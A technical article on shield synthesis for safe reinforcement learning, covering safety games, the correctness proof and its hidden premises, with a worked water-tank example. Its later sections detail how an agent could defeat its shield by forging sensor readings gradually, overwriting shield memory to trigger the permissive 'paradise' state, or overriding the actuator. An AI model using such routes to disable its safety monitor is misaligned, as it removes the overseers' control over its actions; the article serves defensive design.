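# Shield synthesis when the agent can affect the shield's own sensors, memory and actuators

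## How a safety shield is synthesized

A safety shield sits between a controller and the system it controls, and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation of a stated safety rule. An algorithm computes the shield from the rule and a model of the system, so engineers don't write it by hand. The algorithm also provides a proof that, if the model is right, the rule holds whatever the controller does. This computation is called shield synthesis. It belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits mathematically. Researchers first used it for digital hardware and then applied it to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

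Shields are useful in reinforcement learning because an agent has to try actions before it knows what they do, and some of them cause damage. The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) lists two other remedies: engineers can change the reward to penalize unsafe actions, or they can add a separate cost function as a constraint. A penalty discourages unsafe actions but still allows them, while a shield blocks them before they take effect.

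The *agent* is the controller whose actions pass through the shield, and the *plant* is the system those actions drive. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the plant moves from its current state to the next. Papers on shielding usually describe the plant as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and gives, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state.

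### Safety properties and abstractions

A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens. More precisely, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a property that any violating behaviour breaks within finitely many steps, after which no continuation can repair the violation. "The water level never falls below one litre" is a safety property. So is "a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds", although checking it requires counting how long the valve has been open. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, because no finite stretch of flight proves that the drone will never arrive.

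Synthesis requires the property to be written as a *safety automaton*, a finite-state machine that reads one symbol per step and has a set $F$ of safe states. A behaviour satisfies the property if the machine never leaves $F$ while reading it. In the version of Alshiekh and colleagues, each symbol is a pair $(l, a)$, where $a$ is the action the plant executed and the label $l$ is the part of the plant's state that matters for safety. An "observer function" $f$ computes $l$ from the full state. The automaton for the one-litre rule needs a single safe state and an error state. The automaton for the valve rule needs several safe states to keep track of how long the valve has been open.

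Synthesizing a shield requires a model of how the plant moves as well as a safety automaton. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, where the automaton recognises the fall but the car has to brake long before it. The algorithm uses the model, called the *abstraction*, to work out how long before. The abstraction is a second automaton over the same pairs of labels and actions, and its only requirement is that it permit every behaviour the real plant can show. It can be coarse, permit extra behaviours, leave out all probabilities, and have finitely many states even where the plant has infinitely many. Extra behaviours make the shield stricter than it needs to be, and a missing behaviour makes it unsound.

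### Before the agent or after it

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield. In the first, *preemptive* shielding, the shield acts before the agent. At every step it works out which actions are safe and gives the agent a list to choose from. The learning algorithm must therefore be able to choose from a restricted set of actions. Könighofer and colleagues point out that several common algorithms already have "masked" versions that do this.

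In *post-posed* shielding, the agent chooses an action first. The shield leaves it unchanged if it is safe and replaces it with a safe action otherwise. This works with any agent, including one that has finished learning, and the agent does not need to know that the shield exists. The agent may submit a ranking of actions instead of a single one. The shield then executes the highest-ranked safe action and chooses an unranked action only if every ranked one is unsafe.

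Recent papers shorten the names to pre-shield and post-shield. The choice between them hardly affects safety, because both rely on the same calculation.

### The game

That calculation treats safety as a two-player game. Alshiekh and colleagues form the product of the two automata, so each game state is a pair $(q, q_M)$, where $q$ is the current state of the safety automaton and $q_M$ is the current state of the abstraction. In each round, the *environment player* first chooses the next label $l$, which represents the plant's behavior. The *system player* sees the label and chooses an action $a$. Both automata then read $(l, a)$ and advance.

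The system player wins if the safety automaton never enters an unsafe state, which makes this a *safety game*. The system player also wins if the plant departs from the abstraction, because the shield's guarantee covers only plants that fit the model. The game does not use probabilities, and the environment player may do anything the abstraction permits the plant to do, at the worst possible moment.

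The *winning region*, written $W$, is the set of states from which the system player can stay safe whatever the environment player does. The algorithm finds it by working backwards from the unsafe states. In *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) the computation has the following form, where $V_A$ contains the positions at which the system player moves, $V_B$ those at which the environment player moves, and $\mathrm{Succ}(v)$ the positions that can follow $v$:

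$$\mathrm{Attr}_0 = \mathrm{Bad}$$

$$\mathrm{Attr}_{i+1} = \mathrm{Attr}_i \cup \{v \in V_B : \mathrm{Succ}(v) \cap \mathrm{Attr}_i \neq \emptyset\} \cup \{v \in V_A : \mathrm{Succ}(v) \subseteq \mathrm{Attr}_i\}$$

The procedure starts with the set of bad positions. Each pass adds every position where the environment player can move into the set and every position where the system player cannot avoid moving into it. When a pass adds nothing, the positions outside the set form the winning region. The procedure must stop because the game is finite, and Könighofer and colleagues note that it takes time linear in the size of the game graph.

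*Reachability and Safety Games under TSO Semantics* (2024), a paper on games over concurrent programs, states two standard facts that make the result usable as a program. Every position of a safety game is winning for exactly one of the players. The winner needs no memory of how the play reached that position, so a rule that maps each position to a move is enough.

### Reading the shield off the winning region

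A solved game gives the shield almost for free. Write $g$ for the current game state and $\delta(g, l, a)$ for the state that follows when the label is $l$ and the action is $a$. The preemptive shield of Alshiekh and colleagues offers the set

$$\lambda(g, l) = \{a : \delta(g, l, a) \in W\}$$

which contains every action that keeps the game inside the winning region. The set is never empty as long as $g$ itself lies in $W$: from a winning state, the system player has a good answer to every label. The post-posed shield tests the agent's proposal against the same condition. If $\delta(g, l, a)$ lies in $W$, the action $a$ goes through, and otherwise the shield executes some fixed alternative $a'$ that passes the test.

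The shield is a state machine that stores $g$ and updates it after each step, using the label it just read and the action that just went through. It generally needs this memory because a label such as "94 litres" doesn't show how long the valve has been in its present position.

The 94 litres come from the paper's example, a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. It flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the inlet valve is open, and not at all when the valve is shut. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear on the valve. The safety automaton has six safe states, which record the valve's setting and how much of the three seconds remains. The abstraction divides the water level into 100 one-litre bands, so combining the safe states with the bands gives 600 pairs. Alshiekh and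 colleagues merge all the states in which the specification has failed into one error state, and all those in which the abstraction has failed into one "paradise" state, which gives a game of 602 states.

Most of these states are winning. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. An open valve stays open for three seconds, and with full inflow and no outflow the tank gains 6 litres in that time. A tank that starts at 93 ends at 99, but one that starts at 94 reaches 100, which is an overflow. Closing the valve stops the inflow for three seconds, during which the tank can lose 3 litres, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level is at least 4.

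The backward computation derives both limits, neither of which appears in the specification. It marks as lost a tank at 98 litres whose valve must stay open for another second, then one at 96 litres whose valve must stay open for another two seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres is therefore unacceptable. A tank at 94 litres with its valve shut is not lost, because the valve can stay shut. Synthesis of the post-posed version took less than a second.

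*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that follows the same pattern. A solver computes the shield offline, and a wrapper around the agent's training loop enforces it online. TempestPy also handles probabilities by assigning a risk to each action in each state. The risk is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield accepts actions whose risk is below a threshold that the user sets. If no action in a state meets the threshold, the pre-shield offers the least risky ones. If adversarial choices replace all the probabilities and the horizon is infinite, each risk is either 0 or 1, and the problem becomes the game described above.

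TempestPy requires the user to write a translation function, $\tau$, which is not part of the underlying mathematics. It maps the output of the agent's training environment to a state of the abstract model. In the simplest case $\tau$ copies a few coordinates, and in other cases it rounds continuous measurements into bands. The shield then looks up its output for the state that $\tau$ returns.

### A tank with five levels

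A 602-state game is too large to solve on paper, so this subsection uses a tank example small enough for a reader to check every line by hand. The example is not taken from a published source.

The tank's level is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Levels 1 to 3 are safe. At 0 the tank has run dry, and at 4 it has overflowed. The two actions are opening the valve, which either raises the level by one or leaves it unchanged, and closing the valve, which either lowers it by one or leaves it unchanged. In both cases, the environment player decides whether the level changes. A sensor sends the shield a report of the level, called a *reading*. For now, we assume that the reading always equals the true level.

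| Level | "Open" can lead to | "Close" can lead to | The shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 | open |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | open, close |
| 3 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 | close |

The backward computation starts from the unsafe set {0, 4} and looks for safe levels at which both actions could lead into it. It finds none, because the system player can safely open at level 1, close at level 3, and do either at level 2. The first pass adds nothing, so the computation stops and the winning region is {1, 2, 3}. Following the table, the shield allows only "open" at level 1, only "close" at level 3, and both at level 2. A preemptive shield shows the agent these allowed actions. A post-posed shield replaces a proposal to open at level 3 with "close".

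This shield needs no memory, because the current reading is enough to determine which actions are safe. More generally, according to Alshiekh and colleagues, a shield needs only one working state, and is in effect a lookup table, if the specification only restricts which labels may occur and the latest label determines the state of the abstraction.

Under this simple rule, every safe level is also a winning one, so the shield looks only one step ahead. This would no longer hold if the valve had to keep each setting for at least two steps. A tank at level 3 whose valve opened one step ago would then be safe but not winning, because the valve has to stay open and the level may rise to 4. Likewise, level 1 would not be winning if the valve closed one step ago. The shield would have to refuse any change of setting at level 2, and it would need memory to do so. The rest of the discussion uses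 the simpler rule.

### The shield as a component in series

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed shields for hardware designs before they were used in reinforcement learning. It considered designs that are too complex to verify, or that come from a supplier who doesn't share the source code. The shield is attached in series with the design. The design receives its inputs and produces its outputs as usual, and the shield reads both and issues the final output, making corrections where necessary. The combined system has to satisfy a short list of critical properties even if the design on its own does not.

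The main example from Bloem and colleagues is a traffic-light controller at a crossing between a highway and a farm road. It must follow three rules: the two lights are never green together, both are red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green passes from one road to the other only through a step in which both are red. The shield synthesized for the first two rules alone has three logic gates and no memory. The third rule requires memory because it refers to the previous step. Bloem and colleagues planted two bugs in a controller and ran it with the shield attached. In step 7 the controller switched green directly from the farm road to the highway, and in step 12 it left the farm road green with an emergency vehicle approaching. The shield output red for both roads in each case and left the controller's output unchanged at every other step.

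Much of the 2015 paper is about keeping such corrections short. A *k-stabilizing* shield may depart from the design's output for at most $k$ consecutive steps after a violation. If a second violation occurs within that period, the shield stops limiting how far it deviates from the design's output and only enforces the properties. A later journal article, also titled *Shield synthesis*, adds "admissible" shields, which are built to work with the design to recover quickly.

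Bloem and colleagues also solve a safety game, but without a model of a plant. Their properties concern the design's inputs and outputs, and the inputs may be anything. This is reasonable for a traffic light, because the colour of the lamps does not determine whether an ambulance comes. It would not work for a water tank, because if the level could jump from 2 to 4 regardless of the valve, no shield could guarantee a safe level. Alshiekh and colleagues add the abstraction, and therefore assume that the model describes how actions affect later labels.

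### The agent is not a player

In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the environment player picks labels and the system player picks actions. The solution is a set of acceptable actions for each situation. The agent is neither player, and only chooses from that set at run time. Every action in the set keeps the game inside $W$, so any choice is safe, and the synthesis algorithm can ignore the agent's policy, reward and competence. This is why a shield can come with a guarantee even when the agent is a neural network that nobody can analyse. Könighofer and colleagues call the system player the "agent player". The name makes sense because the actions are the agent's, but it can mislead, since the system player by definition tries to keep the tank from overflowing, while a real agent may be indifferent to an overflow or try to cause one.

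In Bloem and colleagues' game, the design is part of the shield's opponent. The environment player chooses both the input and the design's output, and the shield responds with a corrected output. The design can therefore be as hostile as the environment and act in concert with it. This gives the design little advantage, because the automaton for the critical properties advances on the shield's output, not the design's. The design's output affects only the bookkeeping about when the shield may intervene, at least if the shield assumes none of the design's properties, as in all the paper's experiments.

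In both games, a proposal has no effect on the plant until the shield lets it through. If an agent tries to flood the five-level tank by proposing "open" at level 3, the valve will close every time. The agent also cannot falsify the reading, because the function $f$ computes the label from the plant's state, and no action in the model changes $f$.

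## What the correctness proof assumes about the shield

Alshiekh and colleagues prove their shield correct in a single paragraph. They consider every sequence $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \ldots$ of plant states and executed actions that the plant, the shield and the agent can produce together. They must show that the safety automaton accepts each sequence after every state $s_i$ is replaced with its label $f(s_i)$, and that the shield offers at least one action at every step.

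### The proof as an induction

The argument is an induction, though the paper doesn't present it as one. Let $l_i = f(s_i)$ be the label at step $i$, and let $g_i$ be the game state the shield has stored when that label arrives.

The run starts in the winning region, so $g_0 \in W$. Now suppose that $g_i \in W$. The set $\lambda(g_i, l_i)$ is never empty in a winning state, so the agent can pick some $a_i$ from it, and the definition of the set gives

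$$a_i \in \lambda(g_i, l_i) \;\Longrightarrow\; g_{i+1} = \delta(g_i, l_i, a_i) \in W.$$

The next stored state is therefore winning too, and the argument repeats. Könighofer and colleagues call the winning region "inductive" for this reason.

Every state in $W$ is also one of the game's safe states, and Alshiekh and colleagues define those as

$$F^g = (F \times Q_M) \cup (Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)).$$

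Here $Q$ and $Q_M$ are the sets of states of the safety automaton and the abstraction, and $F$ and $F_M$ are their subsets of safe states. So at every step, either the safety automaton is in a safe state or the abstraction has failed. If the plant always conforms to the abstraction, the safety automaton stays in $F$ forever, which completes the proof.

The proof assumes a safe starting state, which is easy to overlook. The published abstraction of the 100-litre tank accepts any first reading, including one below a litre, and no shield can prevent a violation if the tank starts out dry. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) proves a probabilistic version of the theorem and lists "initially safe" among its assumptions. Its shield allows an action if the risk of a violation within a fixed number of steps, assuming the safest possible behaviour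 afterwards, is at most some threshold $\varepsilon$. Each step of the induction can reduce the guaranteed probability of safety by a factor of $1 - \varepsilon$, so the probability of a violation within $n$ steps is at most $1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n$. With a threshold of 1% and 100 steps, that bound is about 63%. The probabilistic proof also assumes that the agent never reaches a "stuck" state, where every action exceeds the threshold, an assumption the safety game doesn't need.

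### Five premises

Alshiekh and colleagues list three assumptions: the environment is a Markov decision process, someone has constructed an abstraction of it, and the agent can take the shield's state as an input. The induction also relies on other assumptions, most of which are implicit in the notation.

| Premise | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| The abstraction covers everything the plant really does | The last step, which rules out a failed abstraction |
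| The shield receives the true label | The same $f(s_i)$ goes into $\lambda$ and into the word that the safety automaton has to accept |
| Only the shield's transition function changes its state | The equation $g_{i+1} = \delta(g_i, l_i, a_i)$ |
| The action the shield allows or substitutes is the one the plant executes | The same $a_i$ is a member of $\lambda(g_i, l_i)$ and an entry in the plant's sequence |
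| Reading and correction happen within the step | The label, the set of allowed actions and the executed action all carry the index $i$ |

The five-level tank can show what goes wrong when each assumption fails. Some of these failures can occur only if the shield has memory, as it does in the general construction, so we assume it stores the levels the model allows next. The tank starts at some safe level.

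| Last reading and action | Levels the model allows next | In the winning region? |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1, 2, 3 | yes |
| 1 and open, or 2 and close | 1, 2 | yes |
| 2 and open, or 3 and close | 2, 3 | yes |
| 1 and close | 0, 1 | no |
| 3 and open | 3, 4 | no |

The shield allows the same actions as the one without memory, so it avoids the last two rows, but it can now detect a reading that the model rules out. The table and the failures below don't come from a published source, but each takes only a few lines to check.

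### A failed abstraction counts as a win

Suppose a second inlet pipe lets the level rise by two in one step. At level 2 the shield allows "open", the level jumps to 4, and the tank overflows. The model allowed only 2 or 3 as the next level, so the abstraction has failed and the system player has won under the definition of $F^g$.

Alshiekh and colleagues deliberately counted leaving the abstraction as a win, since the guarantee is only meant for plants that fit the model. This is a sensible rule for solving the game. Without it, the environment player could send the level to 4 from anywhere, so the winning region would be empty and there would be no shield to synthesize.

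Once the abstraction fails at run time, the shield enters the "paradise" state and never leaves it. Every action from paradise leads back to paradise, which belongs to $W$, so $\lambda$ returns the full set of actions at every later step, and the shield keeps running without blocking anything.

Even a small fault can cause this. Suppose the tank is at level 2, the valve opens, and a brief leak lowers the level to 1. The model allowed only 2 or 3, so the shield enters paradise. Opening the valve would still be the right move, but the shield no longer requires it, and an agent that closes the valve can run the tank dry. Alshiekh and colleagues added this limit to the 2018 conference version of their proof, where they say that the shield corrects dangerous actions "whenever the prefix trace is accepted by the abstraction".

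Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback, such as braking or landing, when a system enters a state outside the winning region. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, that condition would never trigger the fallback after the abstraction fails, because paradise is inside the winning region. Engineers would have to trigger it on the failure itself. Even then, no fixed action is safe for the five-level tank when its level is unknown, because closing the valve can empty the tank from level 1 and opening it can overflow the tank from level 3.

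The theorem therefore guarantees that the specification cannot fail before the abstraction does. They can fail together, as both automata do on the label 4 in the case of the second pipe. This guarantee is very useful when a failure of the abstraction would be an accident, because engineers can make accidents rarer or include them in the model. An engineer who knows about the second pipe can let "open" raise the level by up to two in the model and solve the game again. All three safe levels are still winning, and the new shield differs from the old one only in forbidding "open" at level 2.

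An agent that can connect the second pipe itself, or make the shield register an impossible reading, can end the protection at any time without contradicting the theorem. Guarantees of the form "if the assumptions hold, the system is safe" generally have this weakness.

In their 2025 review, Könighofer and colleagues list among their key insights that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model", and that a shield cannot prevent dangerous behaviour that stems from something the model leaves out. In their example, a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision", but it can't make a vision system classify an object correctly.

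### A forged reading

If the true level is 3 and the shield without memory receives a forged reading of 1, it allows only "open", so the valve opens and the tank can overflow at once. Even if a well-behaved agent correctly chooses "close", a post-posed shield replaces that action with "open".

The shield with memory reacts differently to the same forgery. If it has just read 3 and closed the valve, the model allows only a reading of 2 or 3 next. A forged reading of 1 therefore sends it to the paradise state, where it permanently allows both actions. Unlike the shield without memory, it doesn't force the overflow, but the agent can still cause one by proposing "open".

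The agent can also stay inside the model by forging the readings gradually. Closing the valve may leave the level unchanged, so the following run is possible:

| Step | True level | Reading | The shield allows | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | close | close |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | open, close | close |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | open | open |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | open, close | |

At step 2 the shield with memory allows only "open", like the simple one. The agent could already have opened the valve at step 1, when the reading was 2. At the start of a run, the agent doesn't need to forge readings gradually, because the model accepts 1 as a first reading.

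This run undermines the theorem more than the second pipe did. The true levels are 3, 3, 3 and 4, with the actions close, close and open, and the abstraction permits all of these moves. The run violates the specification without violating the abstraction, so even the guarantee about the order of events is false here. The proof shows only that the sequence of readings, 3, 2, 1, 2, is safe.

Recent work on machine perception makes this premise explicit. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, define a "perfect-perception shield" as a map from true states to sets of allowed actions. According to Scarbro and colleagues, existing methods either assume perfect perception or require a mathematical model of how observations arise and how the system interprets them. Both papers address unintentional errors, such as when a neural network misestimates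 an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. Scarbro and Mangal estimate from labelled data how often each true state leads to each reading, and turn the estimates into intervals within which the frequencies can vary from step to step. A forger that reports 1 every time the level is 3 would fit this model only if the interval for that error reached 100%.

### Overwritten memory and overridden commands

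An agent that can write to the shield's memory can disable the shield even if the sensor is accurate. Suppose the tank is at level 3, the valve has just closed, and the shield has stored "2 or 3" as the levels allowed next. The agent changes the entry to "1 or 2". The level stays at 3, and the sensor correctly reports it. Because 3 is not in the stored entry, the model appears to have failed, so the shield enters paradise and allows "open".

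The simple shield has no changing state to corrupt, but its table of allowed actions is still data stored on a machine. The proof treats $\lambda$ and $\delta$ as fixed functions. If the agent adds "open" to the row for level 3, it changes $\lambda$, and the induction no longer applies to the shield that is running.

In the next case, the sensor and memory are intact, but the agent has its own connection to the valve. At level 3 the shield orders "close", the agent overrides it, and the valve opens. The level may rise to 4 straight away. If it stays at 3, the next reading is consistent with a closed valve, so the shield has no evidence of the override and the agent can try again. The first reading inconsistent with the model is 4, and by then the tank has overflowed.

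Preemptive shields depend on this premise more heavily than post-posed ones. A post-posed shield sends the final command itself, whereas a preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions and lets the agent send the command. Unless some component outside the agent enforces the list, the proof must assume that the agent chooses from it.

### Late readings and late corrections

Even when every reading is true, the shield can fail if readings or corrections arrive late. Suppose readings arrive one step late. The tank is at level 2, the valve opens, and the level rises to 3. The shield then receives the old reading, 2, and allows "open" again, which can take the level to 4. The tank can also overflow if the shield's correction is late and the agent's "open" reaches the valve at level 3 before the shield's "close" replaces it.

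Bloem and colleagues required the original hardware shields to correct errors immediately. They contrast this with other run-time enforcement methods, which halt a faulty program or buffer its actions until they prove safe. A hardware shield can't halt the system or insert and delete time steps, and it has to correct an output without knowing later inputs. A shield for a water tank also has to act immediately, because water keeps flowing while a controller waits.

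### Separation by type

In the 2015 paper the untrusted component is a hardware design, and the mathematical types of the functions separate it from the shield. Let $X$ be the set of inputs and $Y$ the set of outputs. The design has states $Q_D$ and the shield has states $Q_S$. In slightly simplified notation, each has a function for its next state and one for its output:

$$\delta_D : Q_D \times X \to Q_D \qquad \lambda_D : Q_D \times X \to Y$$

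$$\delta_S : Q_S \times X \times Y \to Q_S \qquad \lambda_S : Q_S \times X \times Y \to Y$$

When the design and the shield run in series on an input $x$, the shield's next state is $\delta_S(q_S, x, \lambda_D(q_D, x))$ and the final output is $\lambda_S(q_S, x, \lambda_D(q_D, x))$. The design's state $q_D$ affects both only through the design's output, $\lambda_D(q_D, x)$. Two designs that always give the same outputs for the same inputs therefore have the same effect on the shield, even if they work differently inside.

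Four of the five premises follow directly from these types. Both components receive the same $x$, and neither of the design's functions produces an input. Only $\delta_S$ produces the shield's next state. Nothing alters the final output after $\lambda_S$, and all of this happens in one step. The premise about the abstraction has no counterpart, because these shields use no model of a plant.

The traffic-light example shows that the shield's guarantee depends on the wiring matching the types. The small shield includes the formula $h' = \neg p \wedge h$, where $p$ is 1 when an emergency vehicle is approaching, $h$ is 1 when the design outputs green for the highway, and $h'$ is the highway light the shield sets. When $p = 1$, the highway light is red whatever the design outputs. If the design could hold the shield's $p$ wire at 0, it could turn the highway light green while an emergency vehicle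 was approaching. The types rule this out, but a circuit rules it out only if nothing in the design can drive that wire.

Engineers may declare that the design is already known to satisfy certain properties. This optional step can make the shield smaller, but it also lets the design end the shield's guarantee with an ordinary output, without touching a sensor or the shield's memory. The synthesis algorithm counts every play in which the design breaks a declared property as a win for the shield, and Bloem and colleagues let the shield "behave arbitrarily" from that point on. They leave out such declarations in their experiments, which simplifies the construction but allows less freedom in implementing the shield.

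## Writing the shield's parts into the game

Bloem and colleagues could leave the shield's own parts out of their game because the wiring gave the design no access to those parts. An agent that shares a computer, a network or a power supply with its shield may be able to reach them. No move in the original game represents a forged reading, an overwritten memory or an overridden valve. The model had also left out the second inlet pipe, and the remedy was to add it and solve the game again. An engineer can try the same with the sensor, the memory and the actuator. The enlarged game below and its results for the five-level tank do not come from a published source, but the tank is small enough to check the results by hand.

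### States, moves and observations

A state of the enlarged game has four parts, $x = (s, c, m, d)$.

| Part | Meaning | Values for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | True state of the plant | Levels 0 to 4 |
| $c$ | Condition of the sensor | Accurate or forgeable |
| $m$ | Contents of the shield's memory | The levels that the model allows next |
| $d$ | Condition of the actuator | Controlled by the shield or overridable |

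Each round has four moves:

1. The environment player picks a reading $r$. With an accurate sensor it must pick the true level, and with a forgeable one it may pick any level.
2. The system player picks a command $a$, knowing only $r$ and $m$.
3. The valve carries out $a$ if the shield controls the actuator. Otherwise the environment player decides what the valve does.
4. The environment player picks the next level from those the model permits, together with any changes to $c$, $m$ and $d$ that the model permits in state $x$ after command $a$.

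The system player loses if $s$ is ever 0 or 4. The list omits the agent's proposals because the shield has to be safe whatever the agent proposes. The proposals could be a separate move of the environment player, as the design's outputs are in the game of Bloem and colleagues and in *Shield Synthesis for Real* (2019).

In the original game, the environment player already chooses what the shield reads. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) gives "sensor data" and the movement of other agents as examples of what this player chooses. But in the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the safety automaton checks the same label that the shield reads, so whatever the environment player reports is true by definition. The enlarged game uses $r$ for what is reported and $s$ for what is true. Safety depends on $s$ alone, so the earlier run of gradually forged readings now counts as a loss.

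Separating the two means that the system player must now give the same command in any two states that look the same to the shield. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, study software that checks an AI system's actions before they happen. They prove that a check based on limited observations can accept exactly the acceptable cases only if situations it can't tell apart always require the same decision. A tank with a forgeable sensor fails this condition, because a reading of 2 may come with a true level of 1, where the valve has to open, or 3, where it has to close. In general, the shield would have to track its belief set, the set of plant states consistent with everything it has observed.

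### Three meanings of "in the plant"

Several published constructions make the shield's state part of the environment, but only in the sense that the agent sees that state or that the shield stores a state that changes as the system runs. They don't solve this problem because they don't let an adversary write to the state.

Alshiekh and colleagues need the agent to see the shield's state, so they assume that the learner accepts pairs from $S \times Q$ as input, where $S$ contains the plant's states and $Q$ the shield's. If the learner saw only the level of the 100-litre tank, and not how long the valve had held its setting, the rules would seem to change at random, whereas the plant and shield together form an ordinary Markov decision process. Letting the agent see the shield's state doesn't weaken the safety proof, which already covers every choice the agent could make.

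Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, put more into the visible state. Their shields grow less strict as they gather data. In one example, a train has to stop before a fixed point on a track of unknown slope. The slope adds an unknown amount $f(x)$ to the train's acceleration at position $x$, so the shield needs an upper bound on $f(x)$ to know whether the train can still brake in time. A noisy measurement $\omega_i$, taken at position $x_i$, gives

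$$f(x) \le \omega_i + k|x - x_i| + \sigma z_\varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Here $k$ limits how fast $f$ can change along the track, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $z_\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Since any of these bounds may be wrong, the shield has a *safety budget*, the total probability of failure that its designers accept, such as $10^{-6}$. Each new bound uses up its own $\varepsilon$ from the budget.

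In the "shielded environment" of Feng and colleagues, a state $(s, h, b_G, \varepsilon_{\mathrm{rem}})$ consists of the plant's state, a history, the current values of the bounds that hold everywhere, and the remaining budget. At each step the agent chooses a control action and an "inference action", with which it proposes how much of the budget to use and how to weight the measurements. The shield skips any bound that would use more than the remaining budget, and replaces any control action that fails its safety check. A run that starts in a state satisfying the model's conditions is safe throughout with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the initial budget.

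The agent never sees the values of past measurements. If it did, it could measure the same slope many times and use only the most favourable result, which would make the stated probabilities wrong. Feng and colleagues compare this to p-hacking. So a statistical guarantee may depend on what the agent can see, even though a guarantee from a safety game does not.

In all of these constructions, the shield's state is also a register that only the shield updates. The same is true in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which pairs a language-model agent's state with that of a monitor that allows or denies the agent's requests. When the agent reads an untrusted document, the monitor may revoke one of the agent's tools. The agent's behaviour affects the monitor's state, but only through the monitor's own functions.

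*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent take part directly in updating the shield's memory. The shield stores a "violation budget" $y$, the highest probability of a violation it can still accept. Along with each action, the agent proposes a budget for every state that could come next. The shield accepts the proposal only if the expected next budget, under the worst transition probabilities the model allows, is at most $y$. Suppose $y$ is 0.1 and an action leads to either of two states with probability one half. The agent may assign budgets of 0.2 and 0, or 0.1 to each, as long as each budget covers the lowest risk achievable in that state. It may not assign 0.2 and 0.1, because their average is 0.15. The agent can therefore influence the shield's memory, but the shield can refuse any proposal that would break the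 guarantee. The adversary in this model chooses only transition probabilities and can't change the budget or the shield's observations.

The safety proof changes only when an adversary can write to the register. The earlier induction used the equation $g_{i+1} = \delta(g_i, l_i, a_i)$. In the notation of the enlarged game, this becomes

$$m_{i+1} \in \{\delta(m_i, r_i, a_i)\} \cup O(x_i, a_i),$$

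where $O(x_i, a_i)$ contains everything that someone other than the shield could write into the memory at that step. If $O$ is always empty, the old equation returns, however much the agent sees or proposes. If it isn't, the induction has to work for every entry in $O$, including the ones that make the shield allow "open" at level 3.

### Filtered and unfiltered influence

The enlarged game still needs a rule for assigning the agent's actions to the players. Assigning them all to the system player would be unsound, because that player tries to keep the tank safe and so would never forge a reading. The solver would then certify a shield that a real agent could defeat. The environment player can't have all of them either, because opening the valve is one of the agent's actions, and an environment player that could open it at level 3 would win every game.

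The agent's effects on the shield therefore have to be split between the two players, according to whether the shield can block them. A *filtered influence* is an effect on the shield that the agent can produce only through an action the shield sees first and can block. The system player decides whether that action goes ahead. An *unfiltered influence* is an effect the shield can't block. The environment player controls it and will use it at the worst moment. For example, the agent has a filtered influence on the sensor if it has to send its calibration commands through the shield, but an unfiltered one if it can reach the sensor's radio link directly.

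Security researchers have long made a similar distinction. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes an extension of the classical theory of execution monitors that separates *controllable* actions, which a monitor can prevent, from *observable* ones, which it can only observe. Alglave and Cousot make the same distinction with an app that helps a user renew her passport. A safeguard can suppress the app's actions, but it can't stop the user from editing the form after the app has checked it. In this scheme, an agent's use of a direct radio link to a sensor belongs with the user's edits, even though it is the agent's own action.

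It is easy to misjudge which of the agent's influences the shield filters. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) limits its assurance claim to consequential actions that pass through a trusted interface. It also reports an experiment in which three tools for placing records produced a restricted effect without passing through the spatial rule meant to restrict it. An engineer who had listed that effect as filtered would have solved a game that did not match the system.

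An action that passes through the shield can also have later effects that the shield does not filter. For example, once the shield has let the agent install a program, it may be unable to control what the program does. The game can represent this because the environment player's moves depend on the current state, so one permitted command can give that player new moves for the rest of the run.

### Keeping the agent away from the sensor

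Suppose the five-level tank has a third command, "calibrate", which gives the agent permanent access to the sensor's settings. Nobody controls the valve during calibration, so the level may rise by one, fall by one or stay the same. The command passes through the shield. The agent cannot affect the memory or the actuator.

A shield synthesized from the original game does not model the sensor's condition, so it evaluates "calibrate" only by its effect on the water level. It forbids the command at levels 1 and 3, where the level might move to 0 or 4. It allows the command at level 2, since the next level will be 1, 2 or 3, all of which are safe.

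The enlarged game gives a different result, forbidding "calibrate" at level 2 as well. After a calibration at that level, the true level may be 1, 2 or 3, and the environment player can report 2 in every case. Neither valve setting is safe at all three levels, and a second calibration is unsafe at levels 1 and 3, so at least one run ends in a violation whatever rule the shield follows. Under the new shield the sensor remains accurate, so the shield never has to handle a forged reading.

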